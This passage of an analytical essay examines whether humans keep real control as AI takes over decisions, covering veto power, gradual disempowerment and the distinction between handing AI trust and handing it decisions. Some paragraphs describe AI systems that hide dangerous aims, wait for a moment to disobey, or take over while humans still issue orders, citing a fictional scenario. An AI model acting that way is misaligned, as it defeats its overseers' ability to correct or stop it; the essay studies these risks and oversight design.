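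Couriers can usually refuse an order, so they keep one final decision, but the software can take their likely refusal into account. In Pew Research Center's *Expert essays on human agency and digital life*, the forecaster Paul Saffo criticises Uber for this, saying its algorithms calculate how much they can take from a driver's margin before the driver refuses to drive. If a courier turns down anything below £5, the company can offer £5.01 even if the customer would have paid enough to cover £8, so the power to refuse protects the courier only from offers below £5.

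A defender of the retention claim could reply that the important decision is how to set up the system. People at the bank chose the fraud threshold, and people at the delivery company chose what its software should aim for. In Conn's article, the psychologist Joshua Greene asks what decision an AI system could make that a human had not in some sense delegated to it. He thinks people don't mind machines making decisions as long as people have chosen which decisions the machines make.

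This reply makes the claim very hard to refute, because somebody once switched the machine on, however much it now decides. To be testable, the claim must specify a decision, such as whether to lend to a particular business, and include a prediction of when people will stop making it.

Raymond Perrault, a computer scientist who wrote one of the Pew essays, expects people to stay in control where AI is likely to be wrong and a bad decision would do serious harm. He cannot see an AI system ever choosing which house somebody should buy, or life-and-death health decisions becoming fully automatic. That seems right for houses, which people buy rarely and take time to choose. But driverless cars make life-and-death decisions with no human check, and so does Patriot in automatic mode, because waiting for a person could be deadlier than acting without one. The time available for a decision therefore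 seems to matter at least as much as the harm a bad one could do.

### Speed and competition

Even when there is time for a person to decide, a competitor may gain by not waiting. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put this to Schulman in a 2024 interview, borrowing a rule from computing called Amdahl's law. If one step of a process stays slow, speeding up the others helps less and less. For a process with one human step,

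speed-up = 1 ÷ (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

where *h* is the share of the original time that the human step takes and *s* is how many times faster the rest becomes. Suppose a company spends nine hours preparing a bid for a contract and a manager spends one hour approving it.

| Speed of preparation | Preparation | Approval | Approval's share of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9 hours | 1 hour | 10% |
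| 10 times faster | 54 minutes | 1 hour | 53% |
| 100 times faster | 5.4 minutes | 1 hour | 92% |

The manager takes as long as before to approve the work, but her approval now accounts for nearly all of the total time instead of a tenth. However fast the preparation gets, the company can never work more than ten times faster than it originally did. A rival without the approval step could finish in under six minutes. The fourth premise is therefore true only while the work itself is slow, and it becomes less true each year as AI speeds up the work.

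How much a delay for human approval matters depends on what customers pay for. An hour's delay does no harm to a company whose bid is due on Friday, but a trading firm that took an hour to approve each order would miss most of its opportunities.

Schulman agreed that if firms with no humans in the loop outcompeted the others, keeping people in the loop would take regulation. Either every country would have to adopt the rules, or every company that supplies AI models would have to require the same thing. But he thought practical considerations would favour keeping humans in the loop in the near future. He said firms run by AI might do better most of the time but occasionally fail badly, particularly in strange situations. If the law made people liable for those failures, owners would have more reason to pay for human oversight.

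Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues are more pessimistic in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They expect companies that keep strict human oversight to fall behind those that hand substantial control to AI, and possibly to become unable to compete. The title refers to the wider process, a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and government that doesn't require a sudden takeover or a plot by AI systems.

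They argue that these institutions serve people fairly well partly because they need people's work. A government funded by taxes on its citizens has a reason to educate them and keep their cooperation. Governments funded by oil revenue depend on their citizens less and can more easily ignore them. If AI did most of the work, taxes on AI profits could fund governments much as oil revenue does. People would still vote and politicians would still pass laws, but the politicians might rely on AI to advise them on which laws to pass, to draft them, and even to explain existing law.

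On this account, people could keep their formal authority throughout. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want researchers to measure real influence, for example by tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems and how much money those systems spend unsupervised.

Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that could slow it, such as organised opposition or a change in how people see AI. He borrows a historian's image of technology as an open door that people must still decide to walk through. He also thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could cause serious social conflict before the technology arrives.

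Jedlička is right that forces other than competition matter. California took Cruise's driverless cars off the road within weeks of one dragging a pedestrian. Schulman noted in his talk that New York's subway trains still have conductors because their union lobbied for them. But Kulveit and colleagues do consider such resistance, and argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. Resistance can also save a person's job without giving them any control over decisions. If unions secured a law requiring a person beside every AI system, the retention claim could come true as a forecast even if that person never changed a decision.

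### How the earlier steps shape the last one

The person who makes the final decision may have a real choice but very few options. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 applicants for one nursing job. Software cuts the list to three, and a manager interviews those three and hires one.

One way to compare the two contributions is to measure, in bits, how far each narrowed the field. One bit of selection halves the number of options, as from 1,000 to 500. If all 1,000 applicants start equal, selecting one takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. The software supplied log₂ (1,000 ÷ 3), or about 8.4 bits, and the manager supplied log₂ 3, or about 1.6. The manager would supply half the bits if the software gave her a shortlist of about 32.

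The manager's decision may supply less than 1.6 bits. If she hires the software's first choice 90 percent of the time and each of the other two 5 percent of the time, her decision supplies only about 0.6 bits on average.

But the measure can exaggerate the software's role. Suppose the manager had told the software to consider only qualified nurses who could work nights, which left 60 people. She would then have supplied about 4.1 bits through her criteria and 1.6 through her final choice, compared with the software's 4.3. Some exclusions are also so obvious that they involve hardly any control. If 900 applicants had no nursing qualification, any competent person would have ruled them out too.

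The measure also doesn't capture the value of being able to reject all three nurses. Counting rejection as a fourth option raises the manager's contribution to at most 2 bits, but a single rejection could keep a dangerous nurse off the ward and let the manager ask for another shortlist. Bits measure only how much each party narrowed the choice, so they leave out how much the remaining differences matter and who could have stopped the process.

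Jamais Cascio, a futurist, wrote in his Pew essay that the most common situation in 2035 would be people wrongly believing they were in control. They would choose freely, but only from the options a system gave them. Some options would be missing because the system treated them as obviously wrong, and others because they were hard to express in code. He thought the loss would be minor if people could still choose something the system had not offered, and knew that they could.

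Government consultations show how this can happen without a shortlist. When thousands of people comment on a proposed policy, officials may use AI to sort the comments by theme. benjosaur points out that there is often no single correct way to do this. Suppose 400 people write that a new bus lane will make it harder to park outside the chemist. Software could label these comments "parking" or "access to medicine". A minister might add a car park after seeing the first label, or pay for home deliveries after seeing the second. The minister would make the final decision in either case, but the label would have influenced it.

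Two civil servants might also have chosen different labels, so a different policy would not by itself prove that anyone had lost control. benjosaur claims that using AI changes which policies are likely.

The analysts in the trial published in October 2026 made every choice themselves, but most of their choices followed advice that a coin flip had determined. This complicates the evidence from coding agents, which seems at first to fit the retention claim because users made most of the planning decisions and left most of the execution to the agent.

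### Handing off trust and handing off decisions

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, has proposed terms for this situation. In *Types of Handoff to AIs*, a draft from March 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo distinguishes two things that people may hand to AI:

- In a **trust handoff**, people put AI systems in a position where the systems could do them great harm, and rely on them not to.
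- In a **decision handoff**, AI systems in practice make the important decisions, even if a person still formally approves them.

People can hand off trust or decisions on a small scale. A programmer who lets an agent write code without checking it for hidden security flaws has handed off some trust. If she also accepts whatever design the agent suggests, she has handed off some decisions. The AI Futures Project mostly uses the terms for much larger cases, in which AI systems could take over the world or already steer society as a whole.

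Kokotajlo explains the decision handoff with the example of a child king who trusts his Grand Vizier to run the kingdom. The king still has the legal authority to overrule the vizier. But to predict whether the kingdom would invade its neighbour or reform its taxes, an outsider would need to understand the vizier's mind, not the king's.

In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the king has formal authority and the vizier has real authority. This arrangement is common among adults too. Aghion and Tirole observe that a country's president has real control over only a small number of the executive branch's decisions. The comparison with the king suggests a test. If changing the AI system's advice changes what happens, and changing the person in charge does not, people have already handed over the decision.

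The AI Futures Project expects, though not confidently, that most of the powerful people in charge of AI programmes will trust AI systems too early and hand over decisions to them too late. They might let AI systems run their own data centres and design their own successors while the systems could still be hiding dangerous aims, yet insist on a human in the loop for decisions that AI would make faster and better. The claim that people hand over final decisions last would then be correct as a forecast, but people would have kept those decisions for longer than was useful while giving up the more important protection of withholding trust from systems that might be dangerous.

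Keeping the final decision until last could be sensible, because people could trust an AI system not to deceive them and still have good reason not to let it decide everything. Kokotajlo compares the problem to a charity's board choosing a chief executive. A candidate may be honest and obey every instruction but have a different attitude to risk, and might lead the charity in a direction the board would regret.

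Readers who commented on the draft found the terms unclear. One objected that both kinds of handoff are matters of degree, so treating them as events makes it hard to say whether a forecast was wrong. Kokotajlo had classed a world where rival AI systems watch one another as a form of trust handoff, but also as a possible way to avoid it. The same commenter pointed out that a company's employees could destroy it if they all acted together, yet nobody says the shareholders have handed off trust. The commenter preferred to ask how much oversight there is, how good the checks are, and whether one AI system holds power or many competing ones do.

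Another commenter asked about a president who makes all his own decisions but relies on briefings from an AI system. The president would appear to be in control, but he could in effect be handing his decisions to the AI. The consultation example raises the same problem on a smaller scale.

The objections are strongest against using the terms as dates on a timeline, and Kokotajlo accepted some of the criticism. But the distinction is still useful in arguments. If someone warns that a plan gives AI systems dangerous power, promising that humans will make all the important decisions doesn't address the warning, which was about trust.

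### Keeping every decision and losing the ability to stop

For catastrophic risk, the gap between the two handoffs could matter more than the final decision. A company's AI systems might write its software, guard its network and monitor one another, while its directors approve every major plan and the systems carry out each instruction. The directors could go on approving plans for months after the systems had become able to ignore a refusal. The record of approvals would not show when that happened, because an obedient system and one waiting for a better moment to disobey would produce the same record.

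In one ending of *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario by the AI Futures Project, AI systems are on course to take over from about September 2027, but for at least several months afterwards company heads and politicians still argue and issue orders that are obeyed. The scenario shows that there is no contradiction in people making every final decision after they have lost control, though it is not evidence that this will happen.

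A system could also become impossible to stop safely, even if it never disobeyed anybody. If a hospital's AI system handled its prescriptions, staffing and supplies, and nobody remembered how to do these jobs without it, the managers could still switch it off but would harm patients by doing so. To find out whether they could stop it safely, they would have to try running the hospital without it for a day, because they couldn't learn this from the number of decisions they approved.

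One commenter on Kokotajlo's draft thought a trust handoff could plausibly be right even with a serious chance that the systems were plotting against people, if every alternative was worse. Kokotajlo accepts that this is possible and gives the example of an arms race on the brink of a world war. Human approval would make such a handoff safer only if people could still enforce a refusal.

### When an unused veto still works

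A person who almost never refuses a proposal may still have a lot of influence, because others avoid proposing what that person would reject. *Rubber stamp errors*, an essay about organisations, calls this a powerful rubber stamp. A powerless one looks the same from outside because it also approves nearly everything, but in that case the person who makes the proposals has the real control.

Alexander Hamilton argued for giving the American president a veto in *The Federalist 73* (1788). He expected presidents to use it cautiously, but thought it would often have a "silent" and "forcible" effect, because legislators would hold back from bad laws if they feared opposition. He noted that even the British king, who had far more power, had not refused a law for a very long time.

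The British monarch still formally approves every law but has not refused one since 1708, and Parliament does not worry about a refusal when it writes laws. The American veto has kept its force. Cameron reports in *The Presidential Veto* that presidents vetoed only about 2 percent of the bills Congress passed between 1945 and 1992, but the figure was as high as 20 percent for very important bills when the president's opponents controlled Congress. Veto threats were far more common and seem to have been very effective at winning concessions. Cameron adds that nobody has established the veto's overall effect on American law, partly because there are no presidents without a veto to compare.

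This is a fair objection to much of the evidence against human approval. A credit officer who approves 98 percent of loans could still have a lot of influence if the bank's engineers had tuned the software not to recommend the kinds of loans that officers used to refuse. Planted errors, which Mitchell and colleagues proposed for people who review agents' work, could show whether the officer still reads the files.

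A veto can shape what an AI system proposes only if the person who holds it can recognise a bad proposal. *Rubber stamp errors* describes subordinates who start with what they want and then find an explanation their superior will think plausible. A system that is very good at this could win approval for proposals that don't serve the veto-holder's interests. A president considering a bill has advisers, and the bill's opponents are keen to point out its faults, but the analysts in the October trial had only the agent to help them judge its proposals.

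A refusal must also leave the veto-holder better off than an approval would. In the standard model that Cameron describes, Congress makes an offer and the president compares it with what will happen if he rejects it. The same reasoning applies to a city council with a veto over the AI system that runs its power grid. Suppose the system's objective ranks three possible plans in the order A, B, C. The council scores each plan by its value to residents, and the status quo scores 0.

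| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to residents | −20 | +1 | +50 |

Residents would get plan A if the council had no veto. Because the council can reject A, the system has to propose plan B, which is 21 points better. The veto produces this improvement without the council ever using it. But residents still do not get plan C, just as the courier did not get the £8 job.

Now suppose that ten years later nobody at the city can run the grid by hand, so rejecting a plan would cause blackouts that the council scores at −30. If the system proposes plan A again, the council will approve it. The council still has the same legal right to refuse, but refusing is now worse than accepting. The city could prevent this by paying engineers to run the grid by hand for a few days each year so that they stay in practice.
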